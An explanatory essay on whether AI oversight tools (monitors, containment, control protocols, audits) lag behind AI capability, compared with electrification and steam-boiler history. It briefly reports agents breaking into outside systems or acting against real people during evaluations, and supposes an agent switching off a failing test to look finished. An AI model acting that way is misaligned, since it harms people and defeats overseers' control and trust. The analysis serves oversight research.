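# Will oversight and control tools for AI lag behind the capabilities they must govern?

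## What would it mean for oversight to lag behind AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of their work as agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out by running code, browsing the internet and operating other software. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it does and stopping it when it does the wrong thing. The people responsible depend on oversight tools that check an agent's behaviour, restrict what it can do, or examine the company that built it.

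Several researchers and officials think that oversight and control tools are falling behind AI capabilities. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up either. Both statements imply that capabilities arrive first and the tools that make them governable arrive some time later.

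Economists have seen similar lags with older technologies. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) defines a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, can keep improving, and makes further inventions possible where people apply it. A complement is a device, method or form of organisation that another technology needs before it can deliver its full benefit or before people can use it safely. Electric power, for example, did little for factory output until owners had redesigned their factories around it, which took decades. The definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't specify how soon its complements arrive, so if AI is such a technology and oversight tools are among its complements, those tools could be early, late or on time.

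### What the tools do

Suppose a company leaves a coding agent running on its servers overnight, when no staff are working, with instructions to move the billing system to a new database by morning. The agent will run thousands of commands, and a few of them, such as deleting the old records, may be irreversible.

Monitoring means checking the agent's actions and their results, either while it works or afterwards. Where available, the monitor may also check the chain of thought, the text that a model produces as it works through a problem. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is now commonly a second AI model. Its warnings can halt the agent automatically or alert an engineer, and the stored record helps people work out later what went wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and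 unsanctioned strategies among the things that effective monitoring can detect. In the billing job, for example, the agent might convert a price wrongly, look into payroll files that the task does not require, or switch off a failing test so that the job appears finished. How well monitoring works depends on the agent as well as the monitor. AISI uses the word monitorability for the degree to which people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

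Containment requires no judgement about what the agent is trying to do. Engineers decide in advance which machines, files and networks it can reach. If the server has no route to the internet, the agent cannot send customer records outside the company, whatever its reasons. But the agent needs access to the billing database, so containment cannot protect the database from a botched move.

A control protocol is a set procedure for using an AI system safely even if nobody can trust it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives blocking, rolling back and resampling (having the model try again) as examples of what a protocol does with suspicious outputs. For the overnight job, a protocol might let harmless commands through, hold every deletion until an engineer approves it at eight o'clock, and keep a copy of the database so that the company can reverse other changes. Its inputs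 are the proposed command and the monitor's verdict, and its output is a decision to run, hold or undo the command. The company running the agent uses both containment and control protocols, as do frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, when they set agents to work on their own code.

An auditor is independent of the developer and works at a greater distance. The auditor probably never hears of the billing system, and instead examines the developer's systems, tests and safety claims. Those claims may come as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff and to see non-public information about model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. The auditor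 then reports what they examined, what they concluded and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Boards and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and outsiders would get a summary or redacted version. From the audit, the company with the billing system can learn whether the developer's assurances about the agent are true, which it can hardly establish alone. But developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

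### The oversight gap

To say that oversight lags, one has to say how much of it there ought to be. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, supply a vocabulary for this. On their definition, people have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing an AI system's output for errors. The framework then has four quantities:

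- Oversight demand is how much oversight the situation calls for, given what AI systems do and how much is at stake.
- Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff and tools available for oversight, whether or not anyone uses them.
- Oversight achieved is how much oversight people actually carry out.
- The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved.

Chan and colleagues wrote these definitions for AI research and development, the work of building new AI systems, but the definitions apply equally well to the billing job.

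Chan and colleagues stress that capacity does not turn into oversight by itself. It therefore helps to split the gap in two. With $D$ for demand, $C$ for capacity, $A$ for oversight achieved and $G$ for the gap,

$$G = D - A = (D - C) + (C - A).$$

The first bracket is the shortfall that would remain if the company used all the capacity it had. The second is the capacity it has but does not use.

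The gap can grow even while the tools get better. In a hypothetical case, the company's agents make 100 changes a night that someone should check in the first year, and 400 in the second, when there are more agents doing more work.

| Changes per night | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand: changes that need a check | 100 | 400 |
| Capacity: changes the company could check | 80 | 240 |
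| Achieved: changes the company does check | 70 | 200 |
| Gap | 30 | 200 |
| Part of the gap from missing capacity | 20 | 160 |
| Part of the gap from idle capacity | 10 | 40 |

The company's capacity to check changes tripled, and it checked nearly three times as many as before, but the number that went through unchecked still rose from 30 to 200. Even if the company had used every tool fully in the second year, 160 changes would have gone unchecked.

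The percentage of changes checked can rise even as more changes go unchecked. If the company had built capacity for 300 checks a night and used all of it, it would have checked 75% of the changes that needed it, up from 70%, but 100 would have gone unchecked, up from 30. Which figure matters depends on what one unchecked change can do. If a single one can wipe out the customer records, the number of unchecked changes matters more.

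The table also assumes that demand goes up, which it need not do. Chan and colleagues give reasons for a rise: AI systems may make more errors than people, they produce more work per hour for someone to review, and faster progress may raise the stakes of each decision. But a more capable system may also make fewer errors, in which case each change needs less checking and the 400 in the table could have been 90. (AI that automates AI research could push the gap in either direction.)

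For this reason, capability is a poor proxy for demand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a simpler formula, defining the "capability-control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. The formula is schematic, and its two quantities have no obvious common unit, whereas Chan and colleagues compare two quantities of oversight. The paper warns that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary, and that a gap that stays the same size may have been unsafe all along. Both warnings also apply to Chan and colleagues' version.

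There is also no agreed point at which the gap is zero. Oversight costs money and slows work down, and people disagree about how much money and speed they would give up for more safety. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by tracking changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level. It is therefore easier to determine whether the gap is growing than how large it is.

### Invention lag and adoption lag

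The two brackets in the formula correspond roughly to two kinds of delay. Invention lag is the time between the need for a tool and the existence of one that works. Adoption lag is the time between the existence of a working tool and its general use. (The match is rough because capacity includes people. A company can lack trained reviewers even when every tool it needs is on the market.)

Auditing is a clear case of invention lag. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could give, and judge that the top two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company they were examining. Even if a government ordered such an audit, nobody would be able to carry it out.

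Adoption lag occurs when an oversight tool exists but is not being used. In 2026, AI models under evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compromised other organisations' systems, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitors that examine a model's chain of thought already existed. According to *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, they were not running on the affected evaluations, and the misbehaviour was discovered only after the models had got into the outside systems. It is unclear whether the monitors would have caught it.

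AISI had an incident of its own when agents it was testing for hacking ability took sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. AISI then paused its highest-risk tests and, before resuming them, tightened the limits on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Restricting internet access is an old technique, but AISI had deliberately granted access to make the test more realistic by giving the agents the tools a real attacker would have.

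Working oversight tools often sit idle because using them makes an agent less useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes oversight as a significant burden that can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone. If an engineer has to stay up and approve each command an agent runs in a billing job, the company may as well have given the job to the engineer. Oversight also depends on the people doing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can intervene, including permission to act, the relevant skills, a correct picture of the situation and the willingness to take responsibility. A monitor adds to oversight capacity but achieves almost nothing if its warnings go to someone with no authority to stop the agent.

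The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Invention lag requires research, which takes money, experiments and people to run them, while adoption lag requires incentives or rules. Brundage and colleagues divide their recommendations in much this way. They propose research and pilot projects for the two infeasible levels, and insurance and government purchasing requirements to spread the audits that are already possible. Confusing the two kinds of lag wastes effort. If a rule requires a tool that nobody has built, companies will produce paperwork instead, and more research on a monitor won't help a company that already owns it but leaves it switched off.

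In practice the two delays overlap. A monitor that works but costs as much to run as the agent it watches is arguably an unfinished invention, and research that makes it cheaper also speeds its adoption. An invention can also stop working, and then the invention lag starts again. AISI found in May 2026 that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but rely on features, such as reasoning in readable text, that later systems may lack.

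### What would count as evidence

A gap between oversight and capability does not by itself show that tools are late, because a company might have spent too little on tools that had been available for years. To show lateness, one needs to know when the need arose and when a tool that met it first worked. To show a *growing* lag, one needs these dates for several needs. The strong form of the claim would fail if working tools had mostly been available in time and companies had declined to use them, even if oversight were just as poor.

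Test results bear most directly on invention lag. Chan and colleagues propose controlled exercises in which a developer instructs an AI system to sabotage its research work, then counts how often the developer's oversight catches it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has built a similar prototype, and its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports preliminary results on how well monitors catch agents that do side tasks. If catch rates fell with each new generation of agents and better monitors could not restore them, that would be evidence of invention lag. Steady or rising catch rates would be evidence against it. But these exercises measure only capacity, since a monitor that does well in a test may not be running on the server where the agent is working.

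*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates two claims that an independent evaluator should check inside a developer: that monitors run in every setting where the developer uses its agents internally, and that those monitors would detect an agent that went rogue. Failure on the first points to adoption lag, and failure on the second points to invention lag.

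Defects in finished work are a more direct measure of the gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers record what share of AI-made code and analysis is defective, how serious the defects are, how much review each item had, and whether anyone caught the defects before the work went into use. More frequent defects would suggest a widening gap. If agents took on far more work while defects stayed flat under the same amount of review, that would count against the claim that oversight is lagging. It is also useful to list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. A growing list suggests growing demand for oversight, unless the systems have become reliable enough to justify the added autonomy.

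Incident counts are weaker evidence of a lag than they seem. Better detection raises the count, and an AI system that hides its misbehaviour lowers it, so a higher count may reflect improved monitoring. Records of who found each incident, and whether they found it before or after the harm, are more informative.

Developers hold almost all of this information and would collect most of it themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders might struggle to verify it. Many of the measures also record automation that has already happened, so by the time a worrying trend appears, there may be much less time left to act on it.

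## Why did factories take forty years to gain from electric power?

Economists usually cite the American factory when they argue that a new technology has to wait for its complements. A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883, yet manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s. Engineers' extensive writings from the time show roughly when each complement became available and how long factory owners then took to use it.

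### Four ways to drive a machine

The fullest account is *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which uses engineering journals and the records of technical societies to trace how power got from the engine to the machine. Before electricity, a single large steam engine or water wheel turned a factory's "line shafts", iron or steel rods, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from those down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

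Factory owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the machinery. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The change let the mill draw its power from a dam upriver. Small plants often saved money because small steam engines wasted fuel, and printers and clothing makers liked the cleanliness and steady speed of electric motors. In large plants, steam generally remained cheaper. Plants that replaced only the engine still had the friction, the machines set in rows and the risk of a general stoppage.

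Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, gave a factory several motors, each turning a short line shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. A department with no work could switch off its motor, and a broken shaft stopped only one group. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. Fire insurance often became cheaper because belts no longer ran through holes in the floors. Shafts could now point in any direction, so in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings, which would have been very awkward with one central engine. But each group still had belts that slipped and shafting that blocked the light and kept out overhead cranes.

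Unit drive put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. Cranes could reach any part of the floor, roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up tons of steel, and operators could set the speed of each machine. Departments could expand while production went on. But equipping a plant usually cost somewhat more, because total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large as under group drive. A group motor had to meet only the average load of its machines, since they rarely reached peak load together, while a separate motor had to be big enough for its machine's peak.

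### Why the coal bill hardly mattered

Salesmen at first promised savings on coal, but by Devine's figures, fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product. A factory that cut its coal use by a quarter therefore cut its total costs by 0.75 percent at most. Even with belts, oil, labour and equipment included, driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of total cost, and probably closer to a twentieth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

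Factory owners wanted more output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that driving machines with electricity often raised output by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes more, without adding workers, machines or space. If output rises by 20 percent while wages, rent and machinery costs stay the same, those costs fall by a sixth for each item produced, which is far more than a factory could save on coal.

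Crocker's figure of 20 to 30 percent covers electric driving in general, at a time when few factories had unit drive, though writers often quote it as the gain from rearranging the factory floor. It includes the effects of better light, steadier speeds, cranes and fewer stoppages as well as layout. It also came from manufacturers' own reports, and presumably those who were pleased with their motors were the keenest to report. Surveys of the period directed by Harry Jerome, cited in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), provide better evidence on layout. Many factories that put their machines in sequence saved on handling materials, because work no longer had to travel back and forth across the floor. Layout did bring gains, but nobody can say how much of Crocker's 20 to 30 percent came from it.

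### Slow spread, sudden gain

The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside two measures of productivity in American manufacturing, both of which Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick. The 1889 share for motors comes from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), which restates an argument about electric power that the economic historian Paul David first published in 1990.

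| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 to 15 percent in each of the three decades before 1919, and then by 72 percent in the next. David and Wright report that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

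From 1909 to 1919, the share of electric drive in factories more than doubled, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year. Part of the reason is that before the 1920s owners often added group-drive motors to their existing equipment, so they paid for new capital but kept the old layout. David found that the productivity surge of the 1920s was associated much more with motors that drove individual machines than with electrification as a whole.

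Early gains also looked small partly because few factories had electrified. If factories producing a twentieth of all output each gained 30 percent, total output would rise by only 1.5 percent, which statisticians would hardly notice over several years. David shows algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway adopted. American factories passed the halfway point with electric power around 1919.

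### What held factories back

David and Wright blame the slow start largely on old factories that still worked. Suppose, using invented prices, that an old plant makes an item for 90 cents in wages, materials and power. A new electric plant could make it for 75 cents, plus 25 cents for the building, or 100 cents in total. Anyone who needs a new factory will choose the electric design, because an old-style one would cost 115 cents an item with the building included. But the owner of the old plant has already paid for its building, so they keep using it and make the item for 90 cents. This delay is an adoption lag, because the better design exists but the owner has a sound reason not to adopt it. Japan had fewer steam-driven factories to write off, and many of its small workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors. By 1930 its move to electric power was more complete than America's,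 though it had borrowed all the technology.

Electricity was also expensive and hard to get. According to David, engineers had the main components of a universal supply system in place only around 1902 or 1903: central generating stations, and networks that could carry power to distant factories. Until then the real price of power had been falling by 1.3 percent a year. It fell by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, when it reached roughly a fifth of its 1902 level. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run. Politics also helped, because utilities largely moved from town to state regulation and could then raise money for regional networks. Factories generated the current for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought it for 57 percent.

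Power was a small part of production cost, so the monthly bill probably held firms back less than the need for a power station. A small firm that couldn't buy current had to build its own generating plant, and many could not afford one. These firms had been renting space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a turning shaft, and the utilities made electric drive possible for them for the first time. The delay was therefore mostly invention lag until about 1903 and mostly adoption lag in the years of building networks that followed.

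Factories also needed machines that suited the motors. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools to run from a belt, and bolting a motor onto one brought little gain in control or performance. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their models to motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan thought this was not enough and called for a "complete re-design" of machine tools around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described such redesign as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but operators could not vary their speed without spoiling their performance. This mattered less once factories bought more specialised machines, which ran within a narrow range of speeds.

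All of this is invention lag, though it overlaps with learning. Devine found that engineers argued from 1895 to 1904 over whether group drive or unit drive was better without settling the question, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some jobs. A factory did not gain automatically by converting, because someone still had to work out how to use the new freedom.

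Then, in the 1920s, owners gained both the money and a reason to build, neither of which depended on a new invention. Investment was high, so firms put up new plants designed for unit drive from the start. Labour had also become expensive. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the United States, until the war and then new immigration laws stopped them. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Workers changed jobs less often and employers became choosier about whom they hired, which suited electrified plants, where one careless worker could interrupt the whole flow. David and Wright treat the labour market as a second cause of the surge, largely independent of electricity. They also suspect that the First World War had held back investment in factories, so some of the boom was catching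 up.

The forty years divide into two periods. For about twenty years, from 1883 to David's date of 1902 or 1903, important parts of the system did not yet exist. For another fifteen to twenty-five years, until unit drive became the most common arrangement some time in the late 1910s or the 1920s, the parts mostly existed but owners were slow to use them. The split is rough because the redesign of machine tools spanned both periods. A few manufacturers were already running each machine from its own motor before 1900, so for unit drive alone the delay was nearly all adoption. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that the missing complement was hard to invent, and this caution applies when people use the history of electricity to reason about AI oversight.

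### Why complements attract too little investment

Old buildings and cheap labour explain why buyers waited, but not why a toolmaker, who stood to sell more lathes, took a quarter of a century over a redesign. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies* offers a general explanation based on "innovational complementarities". When the core technology improves, research in the industries that use it yields more. Better applications in turn raise demand for the core technology, and so the reward for improving it.

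Take a motor manufacturer that could develop a better motor, and a toolmaker that could redesign its lathes around motors. The numbers are made up. Each project costs 7. Either one alone creates a value of 8, and the two together create 20, because a better motor is worth more in a lathe designed for it. Suppose the two firms always end up with half the value each. Their profits are as follows, with the motor manufacturer's first:

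| | Toolmaker redesigns | Toolmaker waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Motor manufacturer develops** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **Motor manufacturer waits** | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

The motor manufacturer does better by waiting, whatever the toolmaker does. If the toolmaker redesigns, the motor manufacturer earns 3 by developing and 4 by waiting. If the toolmaker waits, the motor manufacturer loses 3 by developing and nothing by waiting. The toolmaker reasons the same way, so both wait and earn nothing, when they could have earned 3 each. They wait because each project's value is split between them. Once one firm has invested, the other's project would add 12 in value at a cost of 7, but the firm that pays for it keeps only 6.

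Suppose instead that the two projects together create 24. Each firm now earns 5 if both invest, which is more than the 4 it would get by waiting while the other invests. But a firm that invests alone still loses 3. Each would invest if it were sure the other would, but without that assurance both may wait for years. A reliable promise or a joint plan could be enough here, whereas in the earlier version somebody has to change who pays or who profits.

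Real firms also choose how much to invest. Let $z$ be the quality of the motor, $T$ the quality of the lathe, $V(z,T)$ the value they create together, $c(z)$ the cost of developing the motor, and $s$ the share of the value that the motor manufacturer keeps. The manufacturer improves the motor until

$$s\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial z} = c'(z),$$

while the two firms together would do best to continue until $\partial V/\partial z = c'(z)$. Since $s$ is less than 1, the manufacturer stops early. The toolmaker keeps only $1-s$ and stops early too. Complementarity means that $\partial^2 V/\partial z\,\partial T > 0$, so a worse motor lowers the return on a better lathe, and a worse lathe lowers the return on a better motor. Each firm's caution is a reason for more caution in the other. (This is a simplification. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg derive each side's profits from a market instead of assuming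 a fixed share.)

The problem grows as more industries are involved. A toolmaker that redesigns its lathes increases the demand for motors. That demand funds better motors, which also help textile mills and printers. The mills and printers pay the toolmaker nothing for this, so it has no reason to consider their gains.

Some firms found a way around the problem. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge. The supplier of the core technology thus paid for part of the complement and recovered the money by selling electricity. Toolmakers had no such arrangement, but incentives were not the only reason they were slow, because better designs also had to wait for better steel.

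### The productivity J-curve

A technology can also look worse than it is while firms are building its complements, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Much of what a firm needs to use a new technology is intangible, such as new procedures, trained staff and redesigned workflows. Building these takes labour and money, but national accounts mostly don't record the result as an asset.

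A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make 1,000 items a month. The owner takes ten of them off production to plan a new layout, and output drops to 900. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they count the items but not the plan, which is also valuable. When the new layout is running, the same 100 workers make 1,100 items, and measured productivity rises by 22 percent. Some of that rise is the return on the uncounted planning, so the statistics first understate productivity growth and later overstate it. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* uses David's story to make a similar point, that early learning and investment can make an innovation look harmful to productivity.

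The J-curve probably describes computers better than it describes factory electrification. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, and finds that productivity growth tended to be lower in those two eras, but two eras are a small sample. The table above also gives some reason to doubt that electrification followed a J-curve. Output per unit of capital did fall by half between 1879 and 1919, as the curve would predict, but more than half of that fall had happened by 1899, when electricity drove less than 5 percent of the machinery, so something else must have caused most of it. The duplicated motors and shafts of the group-drive years were also ordinary visible capital, which accountants did record.

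### How sound is the electricity story?

According to Petralia (2018), Moser and Nicholas (2004) compared a sample of patents that belonged to publicly traded companies in the 1920s with the criteria for a general-purpose technology, and rejected the idea that electricity was one. Petralia draws a more cautious conclusion from this literature, that either no technology meets the criteria or the measures are wrong.

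A 2007 reply, *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, argues that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity, and shows that electrification raised energy productivity in Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes. The objection to patents seems right, because much of the benefit came from owners putting machines in a better order, which gave them nothing to patent. The Swedish result is less helpful because it concerns output per unit of energy, and energy was a minor part of a factory's costs.

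*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) presents a harder challenge. It measures electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. If electricity reliably brings a delayed surge in productivity, it should have done so in all five. American manufacturing did have a surge, but the lasting part is fairly mild after Ristuccia and Solomou separate the long-run trend from the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s. Growth also picked up in Britain and Japan between the wars. In France it rose in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. In Germany labour productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year before the First World War and 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

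The British case doesn't fit the timetable either. In the early 1920s British factories used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had around 1907, yet their productivity was already accelerating. David and Wright's explanation is that latecomers can copy a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. But they also believed that British factories had essentially caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, which Ristuccia and Solomou's figures contradict. American workers had about three times as much electricity as European workers for most of the period.

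Ristuccia and Solomou then compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 to test whether those that increased their electricity use per worker most also gained most in output per worker. The correlation was only 0.22, so differences in electrification account for about 5 percent of the differences in productivity growth. In America, by contrast, David and Wright found that the industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and that this link grew stronger during the 1920s. The British test covers just five years in the middle of a depression, so it would miss any benefit that took longer to arrive. When Ristuccia and Solomou used the part of output growth that labour and electricity could not explain, the correlation with electrification rose to 0.57, which they still consider mild.

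Alexander Field, an economic historian whom Ristuccia and Solomou cite, accepts that electricity lifted American productivity in the 1920s but credits a wider set of innovations for growth across the whole interwar period. He also objects to the label "general-purpose technology", having found that eleven published lists of such technologies had only steam, electricity and information technology in common.

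These objections concern the size of the gain and whether it recurs across countries, not Devine's account of the factory floor. American owners did spend decades using new motors to drive old shafts, and the redesigned factory did come late. Whether productivity then grew faster depended on the country. German industry increased its use of electricity much as British industry did, but its productivity growth did not clearly accelerate.

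## How long did safety inventions take in earlier industries?

Safety inventions are a closer precedent for AI oversight than the redesign of factories around electric motors. The redesign gave manufacturers more goods to sell, while oversight mostly prevents harm, often to people other than those who pay for it. Historians have documented four cases well: exploding steam boilers, railway brakes and couplers that maimed workers, unguarded factory machines, and electrical wiring that started fires. In most of these cases, a working remedy existed decades before it protected most of the people at risk.

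### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure rises too high or the metal becomes too weak to hold it. A safety valve releases steam above a set pressure, but a worker can hold it shut. The fireman of an American locomotive reportedly did so in 1831 because the noise annoyed him. The explosion killed him, and *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes him as the first person to die on an American railway.

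Boiler explosions on steamboats threatened hundreds of passengers at once. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed a Steamboat Act that July. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, explains why the Act failed. It required every steamboat to have a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. Inspectors had to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the Act defined neither term, so each inspector applied his own idea of safety. Judges knew little about steam engines, and most people who understood them were disqualified because they had money in steamboat building. Some judges therefore appointed inspectors with doubtful credentials.

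In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which was racing another boat down the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. It had probably passed inspection. Congress passed a second, far more specific Act 33 days later. The Act listed the materials allowed in boilers, set the number of lifeboats, and required inspectors to test each boiler with pressurized water and pilots and engineers to hold licences. But local officials remained in charge of enforcement. In 1865 the *Sultana* headed north with more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it was built to hold, and a badly patched boiler that broke the 1852 rules. The boiler exploded near Memphis, and the disaster probably killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 a third Act created the Steamboat Inspection Service, a single federal body whose inspectors all had to meet the same qualifications. It could limit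 passenger numbers and investigate accidents.

The gap changed over these years. In 1838 the United States had no written standard for a safe boiler and few people fit to apply one. After 1852 it had the standard but didn't enforce it reliably. (Individual disasters are a poor guide to how much each Act helped, since river traffic was changing too.)

France wrote its standards before it had had a single accident with the new boilers. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, compares French policy with Britain's. In 1823 a French commission that included the scientists Laplace and Ampère proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach, together with two plates of an alloy that melted at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. A state mining engineer in each part of the country had to check the devices and inspect every boiler once a year. In 1828 the government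 also fixed the minimum thickness of the metal by formula:

$$t = 0.018\,d\,(n-1) + 3,$$

where $t$ is the thickness in millimetres, $d$ the diameter in centimetres and $n$ the highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick. This left a large margin for wear. The French worked with a safety factor of ten, while the leading British association of boiler owners later recommended five.

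The British Parliament rejected a safety standard for steamboat boilers in 1817. It didn't regulate them until 1852, and it didn't regulate factory boilers until 1902. Britain was slow partly because it already had thousands of boilers in 1817, so a new rule would have forced owners to replace equipment or given those with old equipment an unfair advantage. France, by comparison, had only about 200 steam engines. British manufacturers also argued that the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules, and that they had every reason to prevent explosions that would destroy their own property.

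They were slow to act on that reason. In 1854 a group of Manchester industrialists founded an association to inspect boilers, partly to head off government regulation. It offered members five visits a year from a qualified engineer, but in the 1860s it still inspected fewer than 2,000 boilers. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to found a company that sold inspection with insurance, and by 1865 it covered more than 10,000. The company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 for insurance. Its competitors multiplied, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

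British insurers' engineers looked inside boilers for corrosion, while French officials made one external visit a year, mostly to confirm that the required devices were there. In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in each country, compared with about 2 in every 10,000 among the British boilers that insurers inspected. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would exaggerate the benefit of inspection. But Britain's overall explosion rate also fell from the 1870s as insurance spread, and differences in who bought insurance would not by themselves have lowered it.

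American factory boilers were much more dangerous than European ones. Between 1882 and 1892 the United States had 20 explosions and 29 deaths per 10,000 boilers, while Britain had 4.9 explosions and 2.4 deaths, France 4.8 and 4.7, and Germany 2.2 and 1.4. An American boiler insurer had opened in 1867 but, according to Fressoz, failed to attract enough customers to reduce the risk, and American engineers did not publish a construction code for factory boilers until 1914. Many American boilers were also cheap machines in remote sawmills that hardly anyone supervised, so the missing code was not the only cause.

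The figures for 1882 to 1892 can't show whether France was right to set standards so early, because by then its system had moved towards the British one. France had dropped the thickness rule and the compulsory annual visit by a mining engineer in 1865, under pressure from industrialists. Gas storage tanks provide better evidence for early standards. France had also regulated these in the 1820s, when some London gasworks were storing gas in sacks and old beer barrels. London set up a board to supervise gasworks in 1872, seven years after an exploding tank killed 12 people, and the board adopted practices that France had introduced half a century earlier.

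### Brakes and couplers

In the 1860s most American railway cars had "link-and-pin" couplers. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron loop into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Employers could judge a man's experience by how many fingers he had lost. To stop a freight train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a wheel on each car by hand. As late as 1893, by McDonald's figures, one trainman in nine was injured that year and one in 115 died.

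George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869. In the improved, automatic version, compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train kept the brakes off. To stop, the driver let air out of the pipe, and the drop in pressure made a tank on each car apply the brakes. If the train broke in two, air escaped and both halves stopped. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, concludes that nearly all American passenger trains had air brakes by about 1877. In 1889, fewer than 8 percent of freight cars had them.

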